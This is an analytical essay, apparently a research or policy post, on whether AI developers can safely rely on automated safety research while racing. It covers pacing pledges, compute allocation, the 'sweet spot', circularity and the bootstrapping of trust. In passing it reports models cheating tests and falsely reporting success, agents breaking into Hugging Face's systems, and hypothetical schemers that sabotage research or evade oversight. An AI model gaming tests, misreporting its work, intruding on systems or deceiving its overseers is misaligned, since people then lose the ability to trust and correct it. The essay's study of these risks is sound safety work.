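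A race to the top may well work for practices that are easy to copy. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. Giving up months of progress is a much bigger sacrifice, and a few job applicants are unlikely to persuade a company to make it. There is also some tension in Anthropic's case, because the company expects competitors to follow its example when it is careful but fears they would race ahead if it paused. Both can be true only if competitors copy precautions that require little sacrifice and ignore those that require a lot. In that case, the race to the top would be least effective at getting companies to give up months of progress, which is the precaution Amodei now thinks the industry needs most.

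### An excuse for almost anything

Another problem with premise 1 is that so many people could use it to defend harmful conduct. Someone who sells stolen medical records can truthfully say that the buyers would find another seller, but we don't usually accept this as a defence. A reckless AI developer could say much the same about its models.

The developers can reply that premise 1 is only one part of the argument, and that a reckless company fails premise 4 because it won't apply adequate safeguards. That answer is fair but incomplete, because each company judges for itself whether it is careful enough. Premise 1 also permits more as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous.

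Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one withdraws and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 19%, so the third developer was adding about 8 percentage points. Now suppose its two competitors become so careless that each has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is 77.5% with the third developer and 75% without it. The third developer's own risk is still 10%, but it now adds only 2.5 points. If it judged its work by the risk it adds, it would find that work easier to justify in the more dangerous world.

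Anthropic's disclosure rules make this reasoning visible, but the policy sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop in a close race. In the November essay, Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This concession is important because it means that even Amodei doesn't think the existence of other developers justifies everything. The limit would be more reassuring as a rule in the policy, with someone outside the company judging whether the condition had been met.

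### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose work on deep learning helped make today's models possible, argues in an open letter that safety-minded researchers should leave frontier AI companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, October 8, 2026). He writes that safety efforts inside the companies aren't slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model.

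Much of Bengio's letter is about fatalism. In September, he had complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are "locked in a race". Altman told the same meeting, "We have a choice in front of us." The letter takes up Altman's statement and argues that the chief executives don't act as if they believe it.

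The letter also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic. He described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues, who had accepted the race and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that important colleagues still at the company said publicly that they shared his fear that the industry was heading for disaster.

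If Coxon's description is right, premise 1 is partly self-fulfilling. Automation is hard to stop partly because the people who could slow it down believe that nobody can.

Bengio rejects the claim that America must reach recursive self-improvement before China, and the similar claims that American companies make about one another. His reason is that neither country and none of the companies is prepared to build AI safely. This doesn't show that the others would stop, so premise 1 could still be true as a prediction. But it does undermine the usual motive for racing, because getting there first protects no one if nobody knows how to control the system.

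The best reply starts with Bengio's concession that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. If all the safety-minded staff left, the companies would probably survive, and the people who remained would on average care less about safety. The danger would remain, and the companies would have lost a check on what they do. This reply holds even if the race could be stopped, as long as the companies would carry on without their most careful employees.

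The reply is convincing for an employee who can discover that a model is dangerous and get the company to hold it back, but much weaker for one whose work mostly helps the company release its next model. Some people can also keep some influence after leaving. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, and in October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Some outsiders therefore now have part of the access that Bengio counted as a reason to stay, though few people can get jobs like Benton's.

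Benton says friends at AI companies feel trapped. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Benton writes that they can stop and let "other, less conscientious people take their place", or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. This is premise 1 applied to a single job, and it has the same weakness. A replacement may be less careful, but may also be less capable or take months to find, and enough resignations at once could slow a company.

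Bengio offers an alternative employer, the nonprofit LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. But Bengio says LawZero and groups like it lack time as well as people. If the frontier companies keep their current pace, they could build dangerous systems before LawZero has anything to replace them, so Bengio's plan works much better if the race slows down.

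### Asking everyone to slow down

In 2026 some developers began asking for more time too. In its June report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, noted that Anthropic included itself among the labs that should prepare for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic also warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious actors continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

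In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

By September, Amodei wanted to use that option. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," the essay said. Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei made clear that pacing did not mean halting training. The plan had three parts:

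- Every frontier company would admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic adopted the part about evaluators on its own. ABC News reported that the rest might be harder, because American companies might need antitrust waivers to coordinate, and Chinese companies would have to avoid speeding up while their American rivals slowed down.

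These calls are consistent with premise 1, which is only about a developer acting alone. Someone who thinks a lone pause is useless but a joint pause is valuable has good reason to ask for a joint one. But the calls imply that the premise can't justify the conclusion by itself. If a few companies and governments could slow automation together, they are choosing its pace, and a careful developer should try to change that choice as well as adapt to it. Anthropic can fairly say it is doing so.

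Amodei also seems to have become more hopeful about coordination. The January essay argued that authoritarian countries would continue even if all the democratic ones slowed down. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could give developers time without giving up America's lead. The November essay still opposes a full stop, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Premise 1 is now only a claim about how long a slowdown could last, which Amodei apparently thinks could be a year or two.

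On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had, on its own, delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So a short pause by one developer increased its safety work, the opposite of what Anthropic, in its policy, fears from a long pause. In the essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for a company in such a close race.

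Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Lotz describes the wait as experimental. Because it covers only capability research, safety researchers could presumably use the new model first, which would be a small practical step towards using automation for safety.

A 14-day wait won't slow progress much at present. If a company produced a new frontier model every 90 days and made no progress during the wait, each cycle would take 104 days, and the pace would fall by about 13%. With a new model every 28 days, the rate OpenAI associates with its Critical threshold, the same wait would cut the pace by a third. The effect would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

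Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep releasing the models investors expect. At a pace of one new model every 28 days, a 60-day wait could cut the rate of releases by as much as two-thirds, so a company that adopted it alone would lose far more than six weeks of work.

This is why Amodei wants speed limits set by law. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* had already described Anthropic's June proposal as a form of arms control that might be imperative but would be difficult to achieve. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American legislation has largely stalled. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party takes control of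 both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may still resist. Until a law passes, each developer decides how long to wait, and Anthropic has chosen less than a quarter of the minimum its chief executive recommends.

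## Whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capability research

How long a developer should wait depends on how much safety work it can finish while it waits. Premise 2 is that automation speeds up that work at least as much as it brings danger nearer. Even if this is true, it may not be enough, as simple arithmetic shows.

### How much faster safety research has to be

Suppose that making dangerous systems safe will take *W* researcher-years, that *L* researchers are working on it, and that the systems are *T* years away at the old pace of progress. Without automation, the work takes *W*/*L* years. Now suppose automation multiplies the safety researchers' output by *s* and the pace of capability progress by *c*. The work then takes *W*/(*Ls*) years, and the danger is *T*/*c* years away. Safety arrives in time only if *W*/(*Ls*) ≤ *T*/*c*, or equivalently:

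*s*/*c* ≥ *W*/(*LT*)

The right-hand side is the time the work would have taken without automation, divided by the time available. If it equals 1, the work was exactly on schedule, and safety research only has to speed up as much as capability research does. If the work was already behind schedule, safety research has to speed up more than capability research.

For example, suppose 100 researchers have 600 researcher-years of work to do, and dangerous systems are four years away. The researchers need six years, so *W*/(*LT*) is 1.5. If capability progress doubles in speed, the systems arrive in two years, and *s* must be at least 3. A doubling is realistic. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. If safety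 research also doubled in speed, premise 2 would be true, but the researchers would still finish a year late.

Some safety work takes the same time however many researchers a company has. Staff may have to watch a model in real use for months, install hardware in data centres or wait for outside experts to finish a review. Suppose this work adds one year. With *s* = 4, the 600 researcher-years take 18 months, so the researchers finish everything after two and a half years, six months after dangerous systems arrive. They would need *s* = 6 to finish on time.

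If the work that can't be hurried takes *D* years, the condition becomes *s* ≥ *W*/(*L*(*T*/*c* − *D*)). As capability progress speeds up, *T*/*c* shrinks towards *D*, and the required *s* grows without limit.

| Situation | *s* needed | *s* needed with the extra year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 safety researchers, capability progress doubled | 3 | 6 |
| The same, with 200 safety researchers | 1.5 | 3 |
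| The same, with a one-year pause in capability research | 2 | 3 |
| 100 safety researchers, capability progress quadrupled | 6 | No value is enough |

In the last case, dangerous systems are only a year away, and the work that can't be hurried takes the whole year. Only a delay would help, because more people or more AI labour couldn't shorten that work.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The condition treats *c* as constant, but acceleration may compound. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Suppose capability progress starts at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every year. The four years of progress in the example would then take about 15 months instead of 24, and a constant *s* would have to be nearly 5. But if *s* also doubled every year, a starting value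 of 3 would still be enough, so compounding is most dangerous if it is limited to capability research.

Nobody knows *W* either, and it may grow. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect alignment research to become harder as models improve, because a more capable model has more ways to misbehave and produces more complicated work for people to check. Researchers also can't do all the work in advance if, as Amodei argues, they learn much less from old models than from new ones.

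Danger probably won't arrive on a single date, and unfinished safety work still has some value. Safety and capability research may also speed up in different places. The company that makes the fastest progress determines how soon dangerous systems arrive, so a safety team elsewhere that triples its output helps only if that company uses the results.

Finally, *s* has to measure progress rather than output, because a thousand experiments that support a false conclusion would not reduce *W*.

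### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith's March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes automation as a competition between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI does better capability research, which produces better AI. In the safety loop, developers improve their safety measures with AI that is already safe enough to use. The improved measures let them safely use more capable AI, which improves the measures further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop or to restrain it.

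Carlsmith counts more than alignment research as safety work, which leaves room for restraint. AI could also help people forecast risks, secure computer systems or check that countries are keeping an agreement to slow down. Some of this may be possible with less capable models than alignment research needs. AI can help meet the timing condition by lowering *c* as well as by raising *s*.

The capability loop is more self-sufficient than the safety loop. Capability research produces a stronger model, which is better at research. Safety research mostly produces the means and the evidence to use a stronger model safely, but capability research has to produce that model. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that if developers hold capabilities back, the safety loop stalls too, because it no longer gets better AI labour. A stalled loop can still be useful, though. At *s* = 3, the 100 researchers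 in the example would do 300 researcher-years of work every year with no further improvement in the models.

A pause may be more useful after AI can help with safety work than before. If automation triples the output of 100 safety researchers, a year's pause allows 300 researcher-years of work instead of 100. Carlsmith finds this argument for a later pause worth considering but not decisive. Early restraint could make later restraint easier by giving companies and governments practice. People also have good reason to doubt a developer that races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment.

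One of Carlsmith's main practical worries is that AI will gain the abilities needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate capability research. Even a fairly short lag can matter. If *c* rises to 2 immediately but *s* stays at 1 for a year before jumping to 4, the team in the example completes 100 researcher-years of work in the first year and 400 in the second. It still has 100 researcher-years left when dangerous systems arrive, even though AI eventually speeds up safety research twice as much as capability research.

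### Work that nobody can score

The main reason to expect *s* to be lower than *c* is that capability researchers can usually measure what they want. They train a model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something harmful in real use, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. Bowkis and colleagues explain that alignment researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model or results from weaker models, and judge what these imply about the system they care about.

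Bowkis and colleagues contrast the "fuzzy" tasks that Leike described with "crisp" ones, where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can do even if it is hard to say exactly how. Supervision is difficult when human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a new theory forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake if it leads a company to deploy a dangerous model.

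The 2026 evidence fits this argument, although most of it comes from experiments with a clear score. Claude agents closed large parts of the gap in these experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the ten-failure study, Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious limitation because developers use a lot of such training to make their models more capable.

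Models also behave worse when a task is too hard for them. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to developer figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the exact rates matter less than the test conditions. Researchers caught these models because they knew the tasks were impossible. When an alignment researcher asks an agent whether evidence shows that a model is safe, nobody has a known answer to check the agent's answer against.

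One good reply is that capability research has fuzzy parts too. METR's estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If AI has to be good at open-ended work to be dangerous, the danger may be approaching at less than double the old pace. But some dangers don't depend on that ability. An attempt to break into a computer network either works or fails, so developers can train models to do it without solving the problem of fuzzy tasks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI still had no reliable way to prove a model safe.

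The other reply is that the results of a lot of safety work are easy to check. In a comment on automated alignment research, Carlsmith agrees that ease of verification is ultimately what matters, and considers experimental feedback and formal methods among the most important things that improve it. A computer can check a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw. Engineers can see whether a model has escaped from a test environment. AI could speed up work like this as much as it speeds up capability research, and perhaps more.

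Even a small amount of slow work limits the total speed-up. If a quarter of safety work stays at the old pace, *s* cannot exceed 4, however fast the rest becomes. If the other three-quarters goes ten times as fast, *s* is 1/(0.25 + 0.075), or about 3.1, which is just enough for the example without the extra year. If the slow part is 30% instead, *s* is 2.7 and the research finishes too late. OpenAI describes the same effect in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck as automation progresses.

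Leike thinks that decisions based on research taste take up very little of an alignment team's time, which would put the limit on *s* much higher. He may be right about choosing projects, but in the early stages of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people also have to judge whether results will hold outside the experiment, whether a model has really improved or only learned to score well, and whether the evidence as a whole is good enough. Making these judgments properly could take far longer than choosing projects, particularly when agents produce ten times as much evidence.

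### Whether computing power slows capability research more

The best argument that automation could speed up safety research more than capability research concerns computing power. In September 2026, OpenAI called computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Capability researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, because a change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. Extra ideas from AI therefore help them little without the chips to run those tests.

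Many alignment experiments are much smaller. A company could run thousands of half-hour tests like those in the ten-failure study without noticeably delaying its next model. Safety research is also a smaller field, so extra researchers may find more good ideas that nobody has tried.

This argument has weaknesses. Small alignment experiments need little compute partly because they use small models, and their results don't always transfer to production models. If most important alignment experiments have to run on the newest models, alignment researchers will need the same chips as everyone else. Running the research agents also takes chips.

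Computing power may also not hold capability research back any time soon. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes preliminary evidence that automated research could radically accelerate progress despite diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. GovAI notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, while automation could add the equivalent of millions.

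Limited computing power probably lowers *c*, but Anthropic has still roughly doubled its pace on well-specified tasks. No comparable measurement exists for safety research, so there is currently better evidence that *c* is large than that *s* is.

### Whether the two kinds of research can be separated

Safety and capability research overlap more than the timing condition has implied so far, because some of the most successful alignment methods have also made models more useful.

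The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI's alignment researchers used it to make language models follow instructions. In 2022, they reported that people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. The method then helped turn language models into popular products, which brought in money for building stronger ones.

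In 2023, OpenAI published another example, in which the method that seemed safer was also better at mathematics. Its researchers trained one model to judge every step of a mathematical solution and another to judge only the final answer. They hoped that rewarding each step would produce reasoning that people could follow and endorse. When the two models picked the best of many attempted solutions to each problem, the one that judged steps chose correctly 78% of the time and the other 72%.

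A method that taught AI good judgement on fuzzy tasks, where nobody can score the results, would also help both alignment and capability research, since capability researchers want models that can run companies and choose scientific problems. The most valuable alignment result may therefore also be one of the most valuable capability results.

Carlsmith lists this kind of spillover among the possible drawbacks of using AI for safety. One reader objected to the essay's separation of safety from capability, arguing that most things developers do affect both. Carlsmith replied that the simplification was deliberate. The separation is still useful because a method can affect one more than the other.

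Under the timing condition, if all the safety work can be sped up, only the ratio *s*/*c* matters, so such a method helps if it raises *s* by a larger percentage than it raises *c*. A method that raises both by 20% makes no difference. But if some of the work can't be sped up, raising both by the same percentage does harm. In the example with the extra year, the researchers finish exactly on time when *s* is 6 and *c* is 2. If both rise by 20%, the safety work takes 22 months, but dangerous systems arrive in 20.

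Some safety work separates fairly well from capability research. Better containment, faster ways to shut down an experiment, and audits that look for misbehaviour do little to make the next model more capable. They may speed up capability research indirectly if a company uses them to justify moving faster, but a company can choose not to.

Spillover also affects which safety work gets done. A company has a clear commercial reason to fund an alignment method that improves its products, but less reason to fund an audit that might delay a release. Outsiders should therefore worry more about underinvestment in the safety work that is easiest to separate from capability research.

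### Who gets the AI labour

Even if AI can speed up safety research, a company still has to assign people, agents and chips to it. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, and its AI systems can do the work of another 10,000. It could divide this labour between safety and capability research in very different ways.

| Share of AI labour assigned to safety | Growth in safety labour | Growth in capability labour |
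|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 times | 12 times |
| 10% | 11 times | 11 times |
| 20% | 21 times | About 10 times |

If AI is equally good at both kinds of research, safety labour grows faster than capability labour only if the company gives safety a larger share of its AI labour than of its human staff. For safety labour to grow 1.5 times as much as capability labour, as the 600-researcher-year example requires, this company would have to give safety about 15% of its AI labour. If AI is worse at safety research, the share would have to be higher. Labour is not the same as progress, particularly when chips are scarce, but the same AI systems could help or hurt depending on how the company uses them.

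Some observers expect almost all of the automated labour to go to capability research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier company will soon have hundreds of thousands of AI workers whose "only objective" will be to make themselves smarter. "Only" is too strong, since some companies already use agents for alignment experiments. But it is plausible that most of the labour will go to capabilities, because a stronger model brings in revenue and keeps a company from falling behind.

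#### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a safety team 20% of its computing power is the clearest test so far of whether a company will reserve resources for safety research. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised share, and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips even though the team's total use never came close to 20%.

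Tech Brew later reported that a New Yorker investigation had found the team received only about 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One confused reply is weak evidence, since OpenAI still publishes alignment research. But the two accounts of the computing power agree, and suggest the team got a tenth or less of what OpenAI had announced.

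The pledge was also vague. According to a person quoted by Quartz, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, a fourfold difference. The 20% also referred to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it was bound to become a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. If the total tripled every year, the pledged amount would be less than 1% of it by July 2026. A company could therefore keep such a promise in full and still devote a very small share of its resources to safety.

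The team lost people as well as chips. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left, including John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Leike, Schulman and Wu were the three people who wrote OpenAI's 2022 plan to hand alignment research over to AI. Some of these departures hurt OpenAI more than the field, since Leike moved to Anthropic. Still, if the safety team in the example fell from 100 people to 80, the remaining researchers would need *s* = 3.75 instead of 3.

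#### What companies disclose now

None of the three developers appears to publish the share of its research staff, computing power or AI labour that goes to safety. OpenAI comes closest by reporting how many agent-workdays its research organisation uses for each day of human work, but it doesn't divide them between safety and capability research. It also estimates how much computing power monitoring uses, but that figure covers watching models rather than research into making them safe.

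The missing figures would be easy to collect, since a company that can count agent-workdays can presumably also record which team requested them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use the most tokens each use more than $7,000 worth a day at customer prices. One of them could use as much in three days as Anthropic spent on its whole experiment with nine alignment agents. A large company can afford much more AI labour for safety, so the share it chooses to assign would be informative.

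Outsiders know little about how the companies automate their research. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a report published that October as a rare look at how companies are working towards self-improving AI. Without regular disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a company gives its safety researchers the extra help that premise 2 requires.

Governments could require companies to give them that help. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, propose moving resources from risky automated research to safety research once a company passes a threshold. A requirement would be harder to abandon quietly than a voluntary pledge, but it would lose much of its value if the threshold came too late. In the two-year example, if safety research only doubled its output in the first year, it would have to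 produce four times its original output in the second.

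## Whether AI systems can be trusted with safety work in time

Finishing safety research on time does no good if the AI systems doing the research get it wrong or sabotage it. Premise 3 is that, for some period, models will be useful for safety research and still safe enough to use.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for a period in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety a great deal but can't take control from humanity, given the restrictions people have put on them. Carlsmith calls the next period the "spicy zone", in which AI systems could take control and people rely on them not to. AI systems can still do safety work in the spicy zone, but only if people have good reason to trust their motives.

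Premise 3 can therefore be true because models can't do serious harm or because they aren't inclined to. Inability is usually easier to establish, because a developer can test whether a model can break out of a locked-down network but can't safely test what it would do with a real chance to seize power.

How long the sweet spot lasts depends on when models become useful, when they become dangerous despite the restrictions, and how fast they improve. Suppose models become useful at 100 points on some scale of ability and dangerous at 130, and that they gain 10 points a year. The sweet spot then lasts three years. If AI doubles the pace of progress, it lasts 18 months. At that faster pace, better containment that raised the danger point to 150 would extend it to two and a half years. If models became dangerous at 95, there would be no sweet spot.

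Even if a sweet spot exists, developers might also fail to use it. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on, so developers might be unable to draw out the necessary ability even if a model has it.

Models improve faster at some skills than others, so a single scale is too simple. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity about 18 months before the date by which it hopes to have an automated researcher. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that an AI able to take control could probably also match the best human alignment researchers, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, models useful for safety work should arrive no later than models that can take over, which is some reassurance about the worst case. But the two could arrive at the same time, and an AI could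 do enormous damage without being able to take over.

The sweet spot also differs from task to task. Models already run alignment experiments that have a clear score, and in August Anthropic still judged that its models had not reached its threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than before, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Premise 3 therefore looks true today for experiments with a clear score.

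The prospect of trusting AI systems with safety work in time looks much less secure for the hardest problems, such as spotting a danger that no experiment has yet revealed or judging whether a large body of evidence shows that a model is safe. As with self-directed research in general, a model that did this work as well as the best people would probably meet, or nearly meet, Google DeepMind's automation level and Anthropic's substitution test. Developers would then get the help they most want only once they needed their strongest safeguards, although crossing those thresholds doesn't mean that a model is about to cause a catastrophe.

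Another difficulty is that a model asked to study how AI systems acquire hidden goals may notice hidden goals of its own. Carlsmith answers that alignment research as a whole has a long-term aim, but each system working on it may need only a short, limited task and little knowledge of its own situation. This is plausible for delegated experiments, but less so for a model that runs its own research programme for months.

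### The circularity objection

Once safety depends on a model's motives, the developer needs evidence about them. This leads to the circularity objection:

1. A developer wants to know whether its next model is safe, and has its current model do much of the research.
2. People can't check all of this research, so they have to trust the current model for the rest.
3. They can reasonably trust it only if they have good evidence that it is aligned.
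4. Good evidence of alignment is one of the main things the research is supposed to provide, and people don't yet have enough of it.

So the developer needs the results of the research before it can rely on the research. In a 2024 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Leahy and colleagues call this an "ordering error" and complain that in such plans alignment "gets implicitly solved" along the way.

Carlsmith replies that people may not have to solve the deepest problems of alignment before they can build an AI that works on them, just as they don't have to do a lot of physics before they can build an AI that does physics. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people must finish alignment research before AI can start, but it doesn't answer step 2. Experiments will usually expose mistakes in an AI's physics whatever its motives were, while the objection concerns results that no experiment will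 test in time.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher mainly through more of the experimental work they already do. If building one required conceptual advances that people couldn't make alone, they would need help from a model that nobody yet had reason to trust.

### Checking the results

Some research is easier to check than to do. For example, one model might report finding a signal inside a second model that appears whenever the second model lies. Finding the signal may have taken thousands of experiments, but people could check it by writing new questions, getting the second model to lie in answer to half of them, and seeing when the signal appears. They would learn whether the signal works on those questions without having to trust the model that found it.

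Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number that should go up. Next comes "normal science", in which people have to interpret experiments or follow mathematics, but further tests can show that they were wrong. The hardest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Much alignment research is normal science, with the advantage that researchers can look inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith would automate this kind of research, then do a great deal of it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research.

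The final judgement that a model is safe belongs largely to the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a developer with ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model isn't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance the model is scheming before any tests are run. Each paper reports one test, which a schemer has a 50% chance of passing and any other model always passes. If the tests are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and a model that passes them all has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being a schemer.

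Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rely on the same false assumption, in which case a schemer would pass every one. After ten passes, the chance that the model is scheming is about 1 in 40, which is 100 times as high as it seemed, even if every paper reports its own test correctly. Reviewers who check the papers one by one won't discover a shared assumption, and papers by copies of one model are especially likely to have one.

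Checking work also relies on knowing something about who did it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a good story. The alibi would be less convincing from a much cleverer suspect, who could have invented it. Similarly, a review that finds no problems is weaker evidence that the work is sound when the model that did it is very good at writing what reviewers want to read.

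Developers can measure how well their checking works before they depend on it. Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in research and seeing whether people can find them with AI's help. In another test, physicists who don't know string theory would try to use AI to reproduce recent string theory results that the AI hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them. If the second team found only 60% of the errors, the developer would know not to base a safety case on review alone. But tests like these require known answers, which are scarcest in conceptual research.

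### Weaker models and the stealth threshold

People can trust a model without evidence that it is aligned if it isn't capable of deceiving them, contrary to what step 3 assumes. A model that can't tell where it is running or plan far ahead may make many mistakes, but it can't carry out a long campaign of sabotage. A developer could use it to check a stronger model's work before solving alignment.

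Weaker models are most useful for checking familiar kinds of work, and they become less useful as the gap between them and the newest model grows. If a stronger model wrote the code for a monitoring tool, a weaker one might well notice that the tool ignores certain records. The weaker model would be much less helpful if the stronger one defended the tool with a new theory of how AI systems form goals. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate the research.

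Google DeepMind's lower threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" covers models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight. This is close to the point where a model's inability stops being a good reason to trust it. Version 3.1 of Google's framework introduced the threshold as part of a new tier for harm that is "significant" but may not be "severe". Google considers this threshold the level above which risks from misalignment may begin.

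The company put the stealth threshold in the same risk domain as AI research because it regards research ability as a "cross-cutting risk factor" that can worsen misalignment, misuse and wider social risks. Research ability is particularly closely connected with misalignment, because a misaligned model can do more lasting damage by training its successors than by answering customers' questions. Misalignment may therefore start to matter at the stealth threshold, and its effects may become severe at the research thresholds. The two kinds of threshold also call for similar safeguards.

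Combining them makes sense, but the rules still allow the circularity problem. Above the stealth threshold, Google can accept the risk if its safeguards have reduced it enough, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that significant harm would require. The second is a judgement that the model is sufficiently aligned, and Google doesn't need to support it with a safety case until a model reaches one of the research thresholds. If AI did much of the research behind that judgement, Google would be relying on the kind of evidence that the objection gives reason to doubt.

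### One generation at a time

Developers could also build trust in small steps, as in Google DeepMind's bootstrapping plan. In the version that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first establish that one model isn't scheming, and each model then helps them assess a slightly more capable successor. This avoids the circularity of relying on a model's assessment of itself. Anthropic's experiment in which Sonnet 5 helped align a slightly stronger model resembles one of these steps, although people had built the audit used to judge whether it worked.

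Even small chances of error add up over a series of assessments. If each assessment is 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%, or about 90% if each is 99% likely to be right. With a new generation every four weeks, the pace OpenAI associates with its Critical threshold, a company would go through ten generations in about nine months. Later checks might catch earlier mistakes, which would improve these odds, but a misaligned model that got through would help produce the evidence for the next assessment.

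Bowkis and colleagues describe several ways the plan could fail. The first model might be scheming after all and sabotage the research. Or nobody might find a way to align the next model, though people would then know they had failed and could stop. Their main concern is that the research could be wrong without anyone noticing, even if the AI has no bad intent. For example, once AI begins to invent its own measures of alignment, a flaw in one of them will affect every later study that uses it. By then, people would oversee the research much as a funding body oversees its grants, by reading reports.

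The size of the steps therefore matters less than it first appears. Small steps help each model understand the next, but after enough of them, people may not understand any of the models.

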